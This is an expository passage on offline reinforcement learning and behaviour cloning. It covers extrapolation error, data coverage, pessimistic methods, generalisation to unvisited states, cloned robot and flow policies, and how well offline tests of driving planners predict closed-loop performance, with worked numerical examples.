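Like the passive agents that learned from another agent's play, a program that learns offline cannot test its own overestimates. During training, it has to compare actions in the recorded states, including actions that nobody took there, and in use its policy may reach states that nobody recorded. According to *Dual Alignment Maximin Optimization for Offline Model-based RL* (2025), this can happen when the policy takes an unreliable action that leads somewhere new, when the run starts outside the data, when chance moves the agent there despite familiar actions, or when the environment changes. Most research on offline learning has concentrated on unfamiliar actions, but a method that handles those well can still produce a policy that fails in unfamiliar states.

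### How one bad estimate spreads

Q-learning, the method behind the DQN, moves its estimate for each recorded step towards the target

r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′),

where r is the recorded reward and s′ is the recorded next state. The maximum covers every action a′ available in s′, whether or not the dataset shows what happens after it.

Suppose the dataset contains only runs along the middle row of the robot's room. Call the four squares before the dock A, B, C and D, and let γ be 0.9 as before. No run goes north from C, so the estimate for that move depends on how the network extends what it learned elsewhere. Say it comes out at 2, though no return in this room can exceed 1. Training on the recorded moves then gives these estimates:

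| Recorded move | Learned Q | Correct Q |
|---|---|---|
| East from D | 1 | 1 |
| East from C | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.9 |
| East from B | 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 | 0.81 |
| East from A | 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.62 | 0.729 |

The robot now turns north at C, because the estimate for that move is 2, which is more than 0.9. The estimates for B and A, 1.8 and 1.62, are also more than twice the true values, so in a larger room the robot could head towards C from far away because of the error. Longer training only fits 1.8 and 1.62 more exactly, since the dataset has no move north from C that could correct the 2.

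Shared parameters can make the error grow. Suppose that whenever the program raises its estimate for going east from B, the estimate for going north from C rises to 1.2 times that value. Each round of updates then multiplies both estimates by 0.9 × 1.2, or 1.08. After 50 rounds they are 47 times as large.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call this extrapolation error. Besides actions missing from the data, they name two sources. When the next state depends partly on chance, a small dataset gives the wrong frequencies for the possible next states. Training also gives most weight to the state-action pairs that are common in the data, which may not be the ones the new policy chooses.

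The researchers tested DDPG, an algorithm for continuous actions, on a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper. An offline DDPG agent learned from data another DDPG agent had collected, and did much worse than that agent in three settings. In the first, the data came from a million steps of very noisy, varied behaviour. In the second, both agents learned from the same data at the same time. In the third, a trained expert supplied the data, but the offline agent soon began selecting actions the expert had not taken, and its value estimates diverged. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reports a similar shortfall in Atari games, where the existing algorithms scored below both an online DQN and the policy that collected the data.

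### How well the data cover a good policy

Theorists measure coverage with the concentrability ratio. For a good policy with visitation distribution d\*(s, a), which now counts pairs of state and action, and a dataset in which each pair makes up a share μ(s, a), it is

C = max d\*(s, a) / μ(s, a),

with the maximum over all pairs. It resembles the ratio in Kakade and Langford's bound, with the dataset in place of the current policy's visits.

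If every recorded run follows the middle row, C is 1 for the direct route. If one run in ten does and the rest go north from A and follow the northern row, C is 10. If no run goes east from A, C is infinite. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, proved that a suitably cautious algorithm needs data roughly in proportion to C to reach a given loss. Halving the guaranteed loss takes four times as many records with mixed data, but only twice as many when C is almost exactly 1. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), no algorithm can guarantee an improvement on the policy that collected the data if C is infinite.

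Older theory required the ratio to stay bounded for every policy, a much stronger condition than covering one good policy. A dataset in which all 60 pairs of square and move are equally common meets this condition, with C at most 60. Che (2025) notes in *A Tutorial* that the condition is hard to meet in a game like Go, where some policy can reach almost any position, so the ratio would grow with the number of positions even if the data were uniform.

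A program that learns from a fixed dataset can combine parts of different runs. Suppose there are ten steps with two actions available at each, and both actions lead to the same next state. A good policy always takes one particular action at each step, while the policy that produced the data chose at random. A complete run of good choices is then 1,024 times rarer in the data than under the good policy, but each individual good choice is only two times rarer. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) notes that the difference between these ratios, one for whole trajectories and the other for single state-action pairs, can be exponential.

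Coverage alone does not make a task learnable. Che's summary of known results includes tasks where the data cover a good policy and the program's formulas can represent that policy's values, yet no algorithm succeeds with a reasonable amount of data. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes that an engineer cannot compute the ratio exactly without the optimal policy, which is unknown.

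We also can't infer much about recovery from a low ratio. The middle-row recordings have the best possible C for the direct route in a room without skids, but they don't show what to do if the robot skids into the northern row during use.

### Keeping the policy close to the data

One way to correct extrapolation error is to take the maximum only over recorded actions. At C, only east remains, so the estimates for B and A return to 0.81 and 0.729. Fujimoto and colleagues built this into Batch-Constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ). One network learns to propose actions like those in the data, another adjusts them slightly, and the policy takes the adjusted action with the highest Q. They proved that, in tasks with finitely many states and no chance events, a simple version of BCQ does at least as well as the recorded policy from any recorded state.

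Other methods keep all the actions but make the estimates pessimistic. *Generalization in offline RL* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2026) defines a pessimistic estimate as one that never exceeds the true Q in the recorded states. A common method subtracts a penalty proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of times the state-action pair appears in the data. With a penalty of 0.5/√n, the estimate falls by 0.05 for an action recorded 100 times and by 0.5 for an action recorded once. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) instead adds a term to the training objective. *Offline and Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Communications* (2025) describes this term as penalising actions outside the data. If it lowers the estimate for north at C from 2 to 0.5, the robot goes east.

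Implicit Q-learning, or IQL, avoids evaluating Q for unrecorded actions. It trains a separate estimate V(s) on the recorded actions in each state and uses r + γV(s′) as the target for Q. IQL penalises V more for being below a recorded action's Q than for being above it, because an ordinary average would include the bad recorded actions and make V too low. Suppose a state has two equally common recorded actions, worth 0.5 and 0.9, and the penalty for being too low is nine times as heavy. V then settles at 0.86, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.7.

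These methods control what the policy learns in recorded states. In states missing from the dataset, the policy's action still depends on how the networks generalise. Weltevrede and colleagues show that pessimism can affect this too, and that its evenness matters more than its strength. In their example, a simulated arm trains in four positions a quarter turn apart and must then work at any angle. If pessimism lowers the values equally in all four positions, the network can still learn that the angle doesn't matter, however strong the pessimism is. If it lowers them unevenly, as can happen when the dataset covers some positions better than others, the network can wrongly learn that the angle matters. In experiments with 50 random seeds, performance at new angles fell as pessimism became more uneven, but stayed near the best possible when pessimism was strong and even.

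### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

Pessimism can keep a policy near its data even when the rewards are wrong. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the rewards in standard datasets with zeros, random numbers or the negated true rewards. On Hopper, policies trained on these datasets often did much better than both the recorded behaviour and a policy cloned from it. They sometimes beat policies trained with the true reward.

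The paper illustrates this with a small grid world in which an agent should reach a key and avoid lava. The recordings stop early when the agent touches lava, but an agent that reaches the key can stay there indefinitely. A pessimistic program assigns a very low value to anything beyond the end of the data, so a run that ends early gets a low value even if every recorded reward is zero. The safest plan is then to go to the key and stay. The clone failed on the same data because copying a recorded action at each step can still lead to a place where the recordings stop.

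Li and colleagues call this tendency a "survival instinct". They proved that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately maximises whatever reward it receives while staying within the recorded states and actions. This produces good behaviour if most ways of staying within them are good. In Hopper, a fall ends the recording, so longer runs usually have higher scores.

The effect disappeared when the data lacked this bias. All HalfCheetah recordings last 1,000 steps, however well the robot runs, and policies trained on them with wrong rewards mostly did no better than the recorded behaviour. Wrong rewards also did more harm on datasets collected from many different policies, where a policy can stay within the data in many ways. The results also depended on the algorithm, and CQL with wrong rewards failed almost completely on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot.

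A high score in an offline test may therefore come more from the choice of recordings than from learning from reward. Li and colleagues recommend retraining with wrong rewards as a control. Their theory also puts an upper bound on how often the policy leaves the recorded states, so if those states are all safe, the policy will probably stay safe. This result applies to the environment that produced the data, and a push or a new obstacle can still move the robot outside the recorded states.

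### Three errors on three sets of states

Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, asked whether offline policies fail because they act badly in familiar states or because they reach unfamiliar ones. They measured the error in a state s as (π(s) − π\*(s))², the squared distance between the policy's action and an expert's, and averaged it over three sets of states:

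- The training error covers the states the policy learned from, which came from 95% of the recorded runs.
- The validation error covers states from the other 5% of the recorded runs.
- The evaluation error covers the states the policy visits when it acts for itself.

A gap between training and validation errors indicates that the policy has memorised particular recordings. A gap between validation and evaluation errors indicates that it does worse in the states its own actions lead to.

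The researchers used six simulated tasks. In two, a four-legged robot had to cross a medium or a large maze. In another, a robot arm did kitchen jobs such as opening a microwave. In the other three, a robotic hand handled a pen, a hammer or a door. They trained policies on fixed datasets with IQL, then let them keep learning by acting, and tracked all three errors over eight training runs per task. For the mazes, they trained experts from starting points all over the maze so that the experts' actions would be a sensible standard wherever the policy went.

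In many of the tasks, online practice improved performance and lowered the evaluation error but not the training or validation errors, which often stayed completely flat. The evaluation error was also the best predictor of performance of the three. Park and colleagues conclude that current methods may already learn about as good a policy as they can in the recorded states, and that performance often depends mainly on how the policy generalises to the states it meets in use.

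A further experiment supports this by changing only how the policy receives its position in the large maze. One clone received ordinary coordinates, and another received the same coordinates converted into a longer list of numbers that contained the same information. Their training errors and their validation errors on held-out recordings were nearly identical, but the clone with the longer list had a lower evaluation error and performed much better.

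The error measure has limits, some of which the paper discusses. When several actions are equally good, it can give a good action a larger error than a bad one. If the expert passes a table on the left, at −1, a policy that passes on the right, at +1, has a squared error of 4, while one that drives into the table, at 0, has an error of 1. The expert may also be imperfect. Park and colleagues suggest comparing the values of actions instead, but report that the evaluation error still correlated strongly with performance.

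The evaluation error can also fall without any change in how the policy acts in a given state. Suppose the error is 0.01 in a corridor and 1 in a corner. A policy that spends 20% of its time in the corner has an average error of 0.208. If it learns to avoid the corner and spends only 2% of its time there, the average falls to about 0.03, even if its error in the corner is still 1.

A flat training error can still be large. Another part of the study compared ways of turning the same value estimates into a policy. A method that adjusts actions to raise Q while staying near the data usually did better than one that copies recorded actions and gives more weight to the good ones, and it matched or beat the copying method in 15 of 16 settings. The six-task experiment used the copying method, so part of the remaining error in those tasks may come from that choice.

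### Wider data and adjustment in use

As a first remedy, Park and colleagues tested collecting data from a wider range of states. They added different amounts of noise to an expert's actions in a maze task and the pen task, then trained policies on the resulting datasets. Performance generally improved as the data covered more states, even though the recorded actions got worse. They advise prioritizing coverage of the states around a good policy's route over the quality of each action. This advice assumes correct rewards. Li and colleagues found that varied data can hurt when the rewards are poor, because the program then cannot reliably distinguish good runs from bad ones.

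The other remedy adjusts the policy while it is in use. On-the-fly policy extraction, or OPEX, changes each action a before the robot carries it out:

a ← a + β ∇ₐQ(s, a).

The gradient ∇ₐQ gives the direction in which the learned Q rises fastest, and β scales the change. For example, if β is 0.1 and Q rises by 0.5 per unit of steering, the policy's chosen steering value of 0.20 becomes 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.25. A related method, test-time training, updates the policy's parameters on the states the policy meets and penalizes moving too far from the original policy. Neither method needs new rewards, and Q stays fixed in both.

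Both methods improved on ordinary IQL in many of the tasks tested, often by a wide margin. The methods work only if the value estimates are better than the policy in unfamiliar states, though the two are learned from the same dataset. A large β would also push the robot towards actions whose value Q overestimates, which is the original problem of extrapolation error.

Synthetic data can also widen the range of states a policy trains on. Errors compound in a learned world model too, so most methods run the policy inside the model for only a few steps at a time. *Policy-Guided Diffusion* (Jackson, Matthews and colleagues, 2024) instead generated whole trajectories at once and steered them towards actions the current policy would choose. Training on these trajectories raised one standard algorithm's performance by 11.2% across simulated walking tasks. The generator itself learned from the recorded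 runs, and the method deliberately keeps its output close to them.

### What online practice corrects

Further practice gives the program data from the states its policy visits. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, across three mazes, the better of two offline baselines averaged 14.9 and the paper's online method averaged 97.0. Such gains show that practice helps but not which errors it removed.

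In the four-square example, acting corrects the estimate of 2 only if the robot goes north from C. It could go from B to C a thousand times without correcting the estimate of 1.8 for B, because the target for B still contains the wrong value for C.

Robohub's *Does on-policy data collection fix errors in off-policy reinforcement learning?* (2020) explains how errors in value estimates can persist even when a program collects its own data. In its example, runs start at the root of a tree of seven states. Values at the root depend on values further down, but the policy visits the lowest states least often. Because the network shares parameters between states, frequent updates elsewhere also disturb the estimates for the lowest states. The program can then fit its targets closely while the targets stay wrong. Updating the lowest states first and working upwards solves the problem in this example.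 A practical version, DisCor, gives less weight to records whose targets are probably wrong. It raised success rates by about 50% on average in six difficult robot tasks.

A policy can also get worse at first when an agent moves from its fixed dataset to live experience. *Adaptive Replay Buffer for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this drop in performance and notes that the cautious training that protects the agent offline can slow its later progress.

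Li, Ni and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* that how much old data to keep depends on the quality of the offline policy. They studied 63 combinations of task, dataset and offline algorithm. The offline policy earned clearly more reward than the average recorded run in 32 of them, clearly less in 23, and about the same in eight. They predicted that the better policies would improve most with methods that preserve the policy, and the worse ones with methods that keep training on the old data. The results matched the predictions in 45 cases and were the opposite in three. In 13 of the 23 cases with a worse policy, the best way to use the old data was to discard the trained network and train again from random weights.

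The paper also found that, in a typical case with a poor offline policy, training only on new experience made the errors on the old data explode within 100,000 steps and the Q-value estimates there diverge. The flat training errors that Park and colleagues observed are therefore not guaranteed. Online practice can damage what a program learned about recorded states while it learns about new ones.

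### Later evidence on the diagnosis

Offline learning can also fail for reasons other than unfamiliar states. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) removed that difficulty as far as they could and found that offline learning still failed on long tasks. They generated up to a billion steps of varied data per task, gave the policies exact positions instead of images, and dropped test goals that might require going beyond the data. The four tasks included moving many cubes with a robot arm and guiding a humanoid through a giant maze. None of the four standard methods they tested solved all the tasks, and all of them failed completely on the hardest cube task. Much larger networks helped on some tasks but were not enough.

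The researchers attribute much of this to errors in value estimates that accumulate over the horizon. They illustrate it with a lock that opens only after a long sequence of correct choices, where one wrong choice sends the agent back to the start. An ordinary DQN bases each estimate on the one for the next step, so with 512 states an error can pass through about 512 updates to reach the first state. If each target instead adds up the rewards from 64 steps before using an estimate, the error passes through only about eight updates. As the lock got longer, the ordinary DQN's performance fell faster than the 64-step version's.

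This result limits the 2024 diagnosis without contradicting it. Value learning may work well enough in tasks of moderate length that unfamiliar states limit performance instead, yet still fail in much longer tasks even when the data cover everything the policy needs. But shortening the horizon is not always safe. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a program that learns only from short segments can fail to distinguish a good policy from a bad one, even with unlimited data.

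In *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) still consider unfamiliar states a practical bottleneck. They add that online practice doesn't automatically remove this bottleneck, because a policy that has learned to avoid everything outside its data explores slowly. They think a policy that will keep learning should keep some probability on untested actions and remember what has happened during the current run.

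Suppose the robot skids into the northern row and its policy sends it north, into the wall. If the policy depends only on the current square, it will choose north again every time. If it also depends on past moves and their results, it can try east instead, without any change to its parameters. This requires offline training to leave east a reasonable probability on that square, even though the dataset has no record of east being tried there. Strong pessimism would tend to remove that probability, but keeping it means accepting some failed attempts in use. Ni and colleagues argue that policies that adapt in this way can still be designed to avoid risk while they gather evidence.

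## Robots and cars that score alike on recorded data and differ in use

Engineers usually test a cloned policy on recorded data before they let it act. Park and colleagues found that the validation loss, which is the error on held-back recordings, can stay flat while an offline policy's performance changes. Cloned policies for robots and cars can differ even more in performance with almost the same loss, and sometimes a single training update separates a good policy from a bad one.

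### Returns that swing while the loss stays smooth

In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) set out to make cloning as easy as possible. They trained an expert to control Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, and recorded 1,000 runs of up to 1,000 steps each, using 900 for training and 100 for validation. The expert always took the same action in the same state, the simulator added no randomness, and the clones' networks were large enough to reproduce the expert exactly.

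The validation loss fell smoothly during training, but the returns swung up and down. From one update to the next, the average return over 20 starting positions could change by more than half of its maximum, while the loss changed by less than 1% of its range. Stopping training one update later could therefore produce a poor walker instead of a good one, and an engineer could not tell which from the loss.

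To see how close the good and bad policies were to each other, the researchers took a clone's weights and computed two training gradients from random batches of data. They moved the weights up to 100 small steps in either direction along each gradient and tested all 40,401 combinations. The loss was almost a flat slope across this grid, but the return changed so sharply that very good and very bad policies were next to each other.

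In the walking robots, updates that hardly affected the imitation loss changed the score drastically. Schaul and colleagues saw the opposite in game-playing agents, whose preferred actions kept changing while their scores stayed level.

### How a feedback loop amplifies training noise

Each training update uses a small random batch of recorded steps (32 in most of these experiments), so the weights keep fluctuating around their best values. On a recorded state, these fluctuations change the policy's action slightly, but the next recorded state stays the same. When the robot acts for itself, the changed action alters the next state, which alters the next action, and so on for up to 1,000 steps. Block and colleagues call this gradient variance amplification.

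Suppose that under the expert's exact rule, a small deviation from the usual path stays the same size from step to step. One clone corrects slightly more than the expert, so the deviation shrinks by 1% per step, and after 1,000 steps only about 1/23,000 of it remains. Another clone errs by the same amount in the other direction, so it has the same loss on the expert's data, but the deviation grows by 1% per step and ends up about 21,000 times as large. Block and colleagues proved that in some systems, the largest drop in return among policies this close to the expert grows exponentially with the length of the run, even though their imitation loss stays small.

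The researchers did not see gradient variance amplification in experiments with simple linear systems at the edge of stability, like the one in this example. It appeared when they added a "cliff", a boundary beyond which the reward drops suddenly. Walking has such boundaries, because a robot that leans a little too far falls over. A policy cloned from an expert that walks close to that limit therefore has little room for error.

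The researchers tried 278 variations in all, which ruled out several other explanations:

- Scarce data was not the cause. The swings persisted when the clone trained on fresh expert runs at every update.
- Changing the type or size of the network did not remove them, though shallower networks were less affected.
- Standard methods against overfitting, such as randomly switching off parts of the network during training, did not help.
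- The bad scores did not come from a few difficult starting positions.

Larger batches and a learning rate that fell faster reduced the swings. Because both make the updates less noisy, this is the main evidence that noise causes the swings, but both also slow training or need more computation. In most runs, the learning rate fell to zero by the end, and the final clones usually walked about as well as the expert. The swings therefore pose the greatest risk for a policy taken from the middle of training or trained at a constant learning rate.

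### Why averaging the weights helps

A cheaper remedy is to keep a second copy of the weights and move it a small fraction γ of the way towards the latest weights after each update:

average ← (1 − γ) × average + γ × latest weights.

Here γ is a setting of the averaging and has nothing to do with the discount factor. The second copy has no effect on training, but it is the one that controls the robot. These are results for three networks on Walker2d, with returns as a share of the expert's:

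| Network | Weights that act | Lowest validation loss | Average return, middle half of training | Gap between best and worst return, same period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, 4 layers | Latest | 0.016 | 95% | 19% |
| Plain, 4 layers | Averaged | 0.016 | 100% | 3% |
| Plain, 6 layers | Latest | 0.015 | 89% | 49% |
| Plain, 6 layers | Averaged | 0.015 | 99% | 6% |
| Transformer, 4 layers | Latest | 0.013 | 84% | 56% |
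| Transformer, 4 layers | Averaged | 0.013 | 98% | 10% |

The transformer with the latest weights had a lower loss than either plain network, and it walked worse than both.

An example with a single weight shows why averaging works. Suppose the right value is 0 and the robot falls if the weight is more than 0.1 away from it. Four successive updates leave the weight at 0.15, −0.12, 0.08 and −0.13. The robot falls with three of these values but not with their average, which is −0.005. Averaging cancels errors that scatter around the right value, but it can't correct a bias that all the versions share.

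The averaging also has to be frequent. When the researchers updated the second copy only once every 100 training steps, its return never got above 35% of the expert's, presumably because the copy lagged too far behind.

It is less clear how far these results extend beyond Walker2d. Swings were much smaller in clones of Ant and Humanoid, two other simulated robots, and an independent check on a simulated quadcopter showed little of the effect. In a small informal test, pushing the expert slightly off course while recording also made the swings smaller. Zhang and colleagues recommend the same kind of noise to limit compounding error, and it may help here for the same reason.

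### Robot arms and high-precision tasks

Successive versions of one policy can have the same loss but perform differently in use, and so can two different kinds of policy. A regression policy maps an observation straight to an action and is trained to minimise the squared distance between its action and the expert's. A flow policy turns random numbers into an action through several passes of the same network. Flow policies and their relatives have become popular for robot arms, partly because of an intuitive argument that if people sometimes pass an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right, a regression policy will average the two and hit the obstacle.

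*Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of policy on 28 benchmarks, using the same network designs for both. Flow was ahead by more than 5% on only a handful of tasks, all of which required high precision. In one of these, Tool Hang, a simulated arm has to make a tight insertion.

The left-or-right argument explained little of the gap. On Tool Hang, flow succeeded in 78% of runs and regression in 58% after training on human demonstrations. The researchers then collected new demonstrations from a trained flow policy that always took the same action in the same state, so the data contained no conflicting choices. After training on these, flow still succeeded more often, in 72% of runs compared with 64% for regression.

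Validation loss did not explain the gap either. A further comparison on Tool Hang gave these results:

| Network design | Policy | Passes per action | Validation loss | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | Regression | 1 | 0.063 | 54% |
| U-Net | Flow | 9 | 0.053 | 58% |
| Transformer | Regression | 1 | 0.084 | 18% |
| Transformer | Flow | 1 | 0.093 | 6% |
| Transformer | Flow | 9 | 0.089 | 68% |
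| Diffusion transformer | Regression | 1 | 0.063 | 20% |
| Diffusion transformer | Flow | 1 | 0.082 | 62% |
| Diffusion transformer | Flow | 9 | 0.080 | 76% |

With both transformer designs, regression had the lower loss, but flow with nine passes succeeded nearly four times as often. The rows for one and nine passes compare the same kind of flow policy with different amounts of computation per action. In the plain transformer, using nine passes instead of one raised success from 6% to 68% and barely changed the loss.

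Network design mattered at least as much as the choice between regression and flow. In the larger set of Tool Hang tests, regression with a U-Net averaged 64%, while flow with a plain transformer averaged 54%.

### Manifold adherence

If the policies are about equally accurate on the expert's states, the difference may lie in the states they drift into. Pan and colleagues propose that flow policies have better "manifold adherence", meaning that in an unfamiliar state they still choose the kind of action the expert took in similar states. They measured it as follows:

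1. Take a state from the expert's recordings, add random noise to the expert's action, and carry it out in the simulator. The robot ends up slightly off the recorded path, but in a state that it can really reach.
2. Ask the policy for its action a in the new state.
3. Find the recorded states closest to the new one and collect the expert's actions there as the columns of a matrix A.
4. Compute the distance from a to the nearest weighted combination of those actions, min ‖a − Ac‖, where the minimum is over all lists of weights c.

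For example, suppose an action is three numbers and the neighbouring expert actions are (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0). If the policy chooses (0.8, 0.3, 0.05), a combination of the neighbours can match the first two numbers exactly. The third number is 0 in both neighbours, so no combination can match it, and the distance is 0.05.

On Tool Hang, flow stayed closer to the expert's actions by this measure than regression did. The researchers suggest that in precise tasks, errors in some directions matter far more than errors in others. When a robot pushes a peg into a hole, for example, a millimetre of sideways error jams the peg, while the same error along the hole may be harmless. A policy whose errors mostly resemble the expert's own variation might avoid errors in the harmful directions.

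This is still a conjecture. The published comparison averages over 32 states and three network designs in one task. The measure can also miss serious mistakes because the weights may be negative, so an action exactly opposite to everything the expert did nearby has a distance of zero. Combining neighbouring actions is also not enough to do the task, since a policy that simply blended the actions from the nearest recorded states succeeded in at most 12% of runs on Tool Hang. The researchers analysed a simplified linear model but still have no explanation for why flow would learn better adherence than regression from the same data.

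### A two-step policy that matches flow

To find out which part of the flow method helps, Pan and colleagues built a much simpler policy, which they call the minimal iterative policy. It has two steps:

1. The network receives the observation and predicts an action.
2. The same network receives the observation and 0.9 times its first prediction, and predicts the action again. The robot carries out this second prediction.

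In training, the network learns to predict the expert's action a in both steps. In the second step, it receives 0.9a + 0.1z, where z is random noise, instead of its own first prediction. If the expert's action is 0.50 and z is 1.2, the input is 0.45 + 0.12 = 0.57 and the target is 0.50. The finished policy uses no noise, so it always gives the same action for the same observation. Unlike a flow policy, it is not trained to reproduce the range of actions an expert might take.

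The two-step policy trained with noise succeeded in 80% of Tool Hang runs, about the same as flow. Removing either the noise or the second step lowered success to 54%. Keeping both but giving the first step no target of its own lowered it to 42%. The noise probably helps because the first prediction is never quite right in use, and a second step trained on slightly wrong inputs can correct it, much as noisy demonstrations teach a clone to recover.

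The match with flow did not hold in every case. On Square, where the policy worked from camera images, the two-step policy with a plain transformer succeeded in 90% of runs at its best checkpoint (a saved version from training). It averaged 4% over its last five checkpoints, a drop that a table of best checkpoints would not show.

Policies with the same success rate can also behave differently. In *How Well do Diffusion Policies Learn Kinematic Constraint Manifolds?*, Foland, Cohn and colleagues (2025) had two robot arms lift a box together and put it on a shelf. The two grippers had to keep the same position relative to each other, and in the demonstrations the control software held this almost perfectly constant. The trained diffusion policies, which are closely related to flow policies, learned the constraint only roughly, and less well from fewer or noisier demonstrations. If the grippers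 give a little, the box can still reach the shelf, but the mismatch may press on it hard enough to damage it. The researchers therefore checked the positions that the policy commanded as well as whether the box arrived.

### Steering a robot back to familiar states

If clones fail because they drift, a program could detect and correct the drift during the run. *Latent Policy Barrier* (Sun and Song, 2025) does this with two separately trained networks. One is an ordinary clone trained only on good demonstrations. The other is a world model that predicts what the robot will see after a given series of actions. It trains on the demonstrations and on practice runs, including failed ones, by unfinished versions of the clone, so its training data includes many states off the expert's path.

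During a run, the program uses the clone's image-processing layers to convert each camera image into a list of numbers, then finds the demonstration image whose list is closest. If the distance between the two lists is below a threshold, the clone acts as usual. Otherwise, the program uses the world model to work out how small changes to the planned actions would alter the predicted distance, and shifts the plan towards familiar views.

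Sun and Song tested five simulated benchmarks, with only 20% of the usual demonstrations in all but Libero-10:

| Task | Ordinary clone | Clone retrained with all practice runs | Clone retrained with successful practice runs | Latent Policy Barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 56% | 50% | 65% | 65% |
| Transport | 68% | 60% | 79% | 85% |
| Tool Hang | 27% | 24% | 29% | 39% |
| Push-T | 51% | 47% | 59% | 65% |
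| Libero-10 | 65% | 50% | 71% | 75% |

Adding all the practice runs to the cloning data made the clone worse on every task, because it copied the mistakes as well. The same runs were useful to the world model, which only has to learn the results of actions, including bad ones. Training a world model on wider data is therefore one way to give a policy the information it needs about states off the path without teaching it to go there.

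On a real robot that had to fit a belt around two pulleys, the method raised the success rate from 55% to 75%, or from 22 to 30 runs in a modest sample of 40. The demonstrations all began from one robot pose and the test runs from varied ones, so the test measured recovery more than routine operation. In a second real task, where an arm had to put a cup on a saucer, the method made little difference from familiar starts but helped substantially when the camera could see neither object at first.

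The correction works only for small, short-lived deviations. It also needs the original demonstrations, practice runs in the environment and a new world model for each task. Returning to a familiar view does not always help, because the robot may rejoin the expert's path at a point where it can no longer finish the task. On Tool Hang, the benefit shrank as the share of demonstrations approached 100%.

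### Steering error and driving quality

Self-driving cars are harder to test because a failed run can kill someone, so researchers have relied heavily on open-loop tests with recorded drives. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) examines how well such tests predict actual driving.

Researchers trained varied networks to steer from camera images in CARLA, a driving simulator with towns, traffic, pedestrians and changeable weather. The networks controlled only the steering, while a programmed expert handled the speed. The researchers measured each network's steering error on recorded drives, then had it attempt 25 trips at a time in a familiar town and in a new one. Steering error was only weakly related to how well a network drove. Two networks with the same error could drive very differently, and one with a very low error could be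 "catastrophically bad at actual driving". Some networks with fairly high errors drove well, so an engineer who used the recorded score as a first filter might throw out good policies.

One reason is that an average does not depend on the order of the errors. For example, two cars travelling at 10 metres per second, both always one degree off course, have the same average error. The first alternates between left and right every tenth of a second and stays within about two centimetres of its line. The second always errs to the left, and after ten seconds it has drifted 1.7 metres, far enough to leave its lane.

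Rare events can also make networks with similar scores behave differently in use. If 990 of 1,000 recorded frames show a straight road and ten show a junction, a network with an error of 0.01 on the straight road and 0.5 at the junction has an average error of 0.0149. It scores slightly better than a network with an error of 0.015 on every frame, but it misses the turn.

Codevilla and colleagues found two ways to make scores on recorded data better predictors of driving quality. One was to test the network on images from extra cameras that pointed 30 degrees to the left and right. Errors on these images predicted driving quality better than errors on the forward view, probably because the images show the road roughly as the car would see it after turning off course. The other was to change the error measure, for example by ignoring small errors and counting only how often the network chose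 the wrong general direction. The best alternative measures correlated with driving quality over 60% better than squared error did.

*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) repeated the comparison in CARLA on 36 longer routes, averaging 1.5 kilometres, with planners that also controlled speed. Its driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty factor for collisions and other violations, so a car that covers 80% of its route with a penalty factor of 0.6 scores 0.48. Recorded and live results matched even less closely than in the earlier study.

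Their own measure gives more weight to errors in frames where the network's uncertainty is high. They estimate uncertainty by running the network several times on the same frame, with different random parts switched off, and measuring how much its output varies. This improved the correlation with live driving by more than 13% over earlier measures. But if the network produces nearly the same wrong output each time, the measure gives that error little weight.

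### Between a recording and a simulator

A planner can also score well on an open-loop test without any view of the road. As Aich and colleagues recount, a 2024 study by Zhiqi Li and others showed that a simple planner that relied on the car's own motion, with no camera input, could compete with far more elaborate ones on such a test. Most recorded driving is uneventful, so a plan to keep the current speed and direction is usually close to what the human did. The car's motion also reflects what the human driver saw. If the driver is already slowing for a red light, the planner can continue the slowing without detecting the light. In closed loop, no human would have started to brake, so there would be no slowing to continue.

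NAVSIM, a benchmark by Dauner and colleagues, is a compromise between scoring on recorded data and closed-loop testing. The planner receives recorded sensor data and plans the next few seconds. A simple simulation then moves the car along that plan on a map of the scene and checks for collisions and progress, so a plan that differs from the human's can still score well if it is safe. According to Aich and colleagues, these scores agree better with closed-loop results than distance from the human's path does. However, other road users follow their recorded movements whatever the car does, so the driver behind won't react if the car brakes. The planner also never has to plan again from where its first plan put the car, so the test misses errors that build up.

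Pseudo-simulation, which Wei Cao and colleagues proposed in 2025, addresses that second weakness. Before the test, a program generates artificial camera views of each scene from other positions, headings and speeds. The planner also plans from these views, and those closest to where its first plan would have taken it count most toward its score. The test thus includes some of the states that the planner's own actions lead to, without an interactive simulator. Cao and colleagues reported that their scores accounted for about 80% of the variation in closed-loop scores between planners, compared with 70% for the best earlier open-loop method.

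All these correlations use closed-loop simulation as the standard, but simulators have errors too. Rendered images differ from real ones, and simulated tyres and brakes only approximate real ones. If a planner fails in CARLA because the pictures look unnatural, a test on recorded real images that gives it a high score may be the more accurate of the two. Aich and colleagues therefore also tested their measure on a real remote-controlled car, which drove a course with five turns and three crossing pedestrians. Their measure's advantage was even larger there. The experiment was possible because a model car can crash without doing much damage, but the result is weak evidence about driving at full speed among other vehicles.

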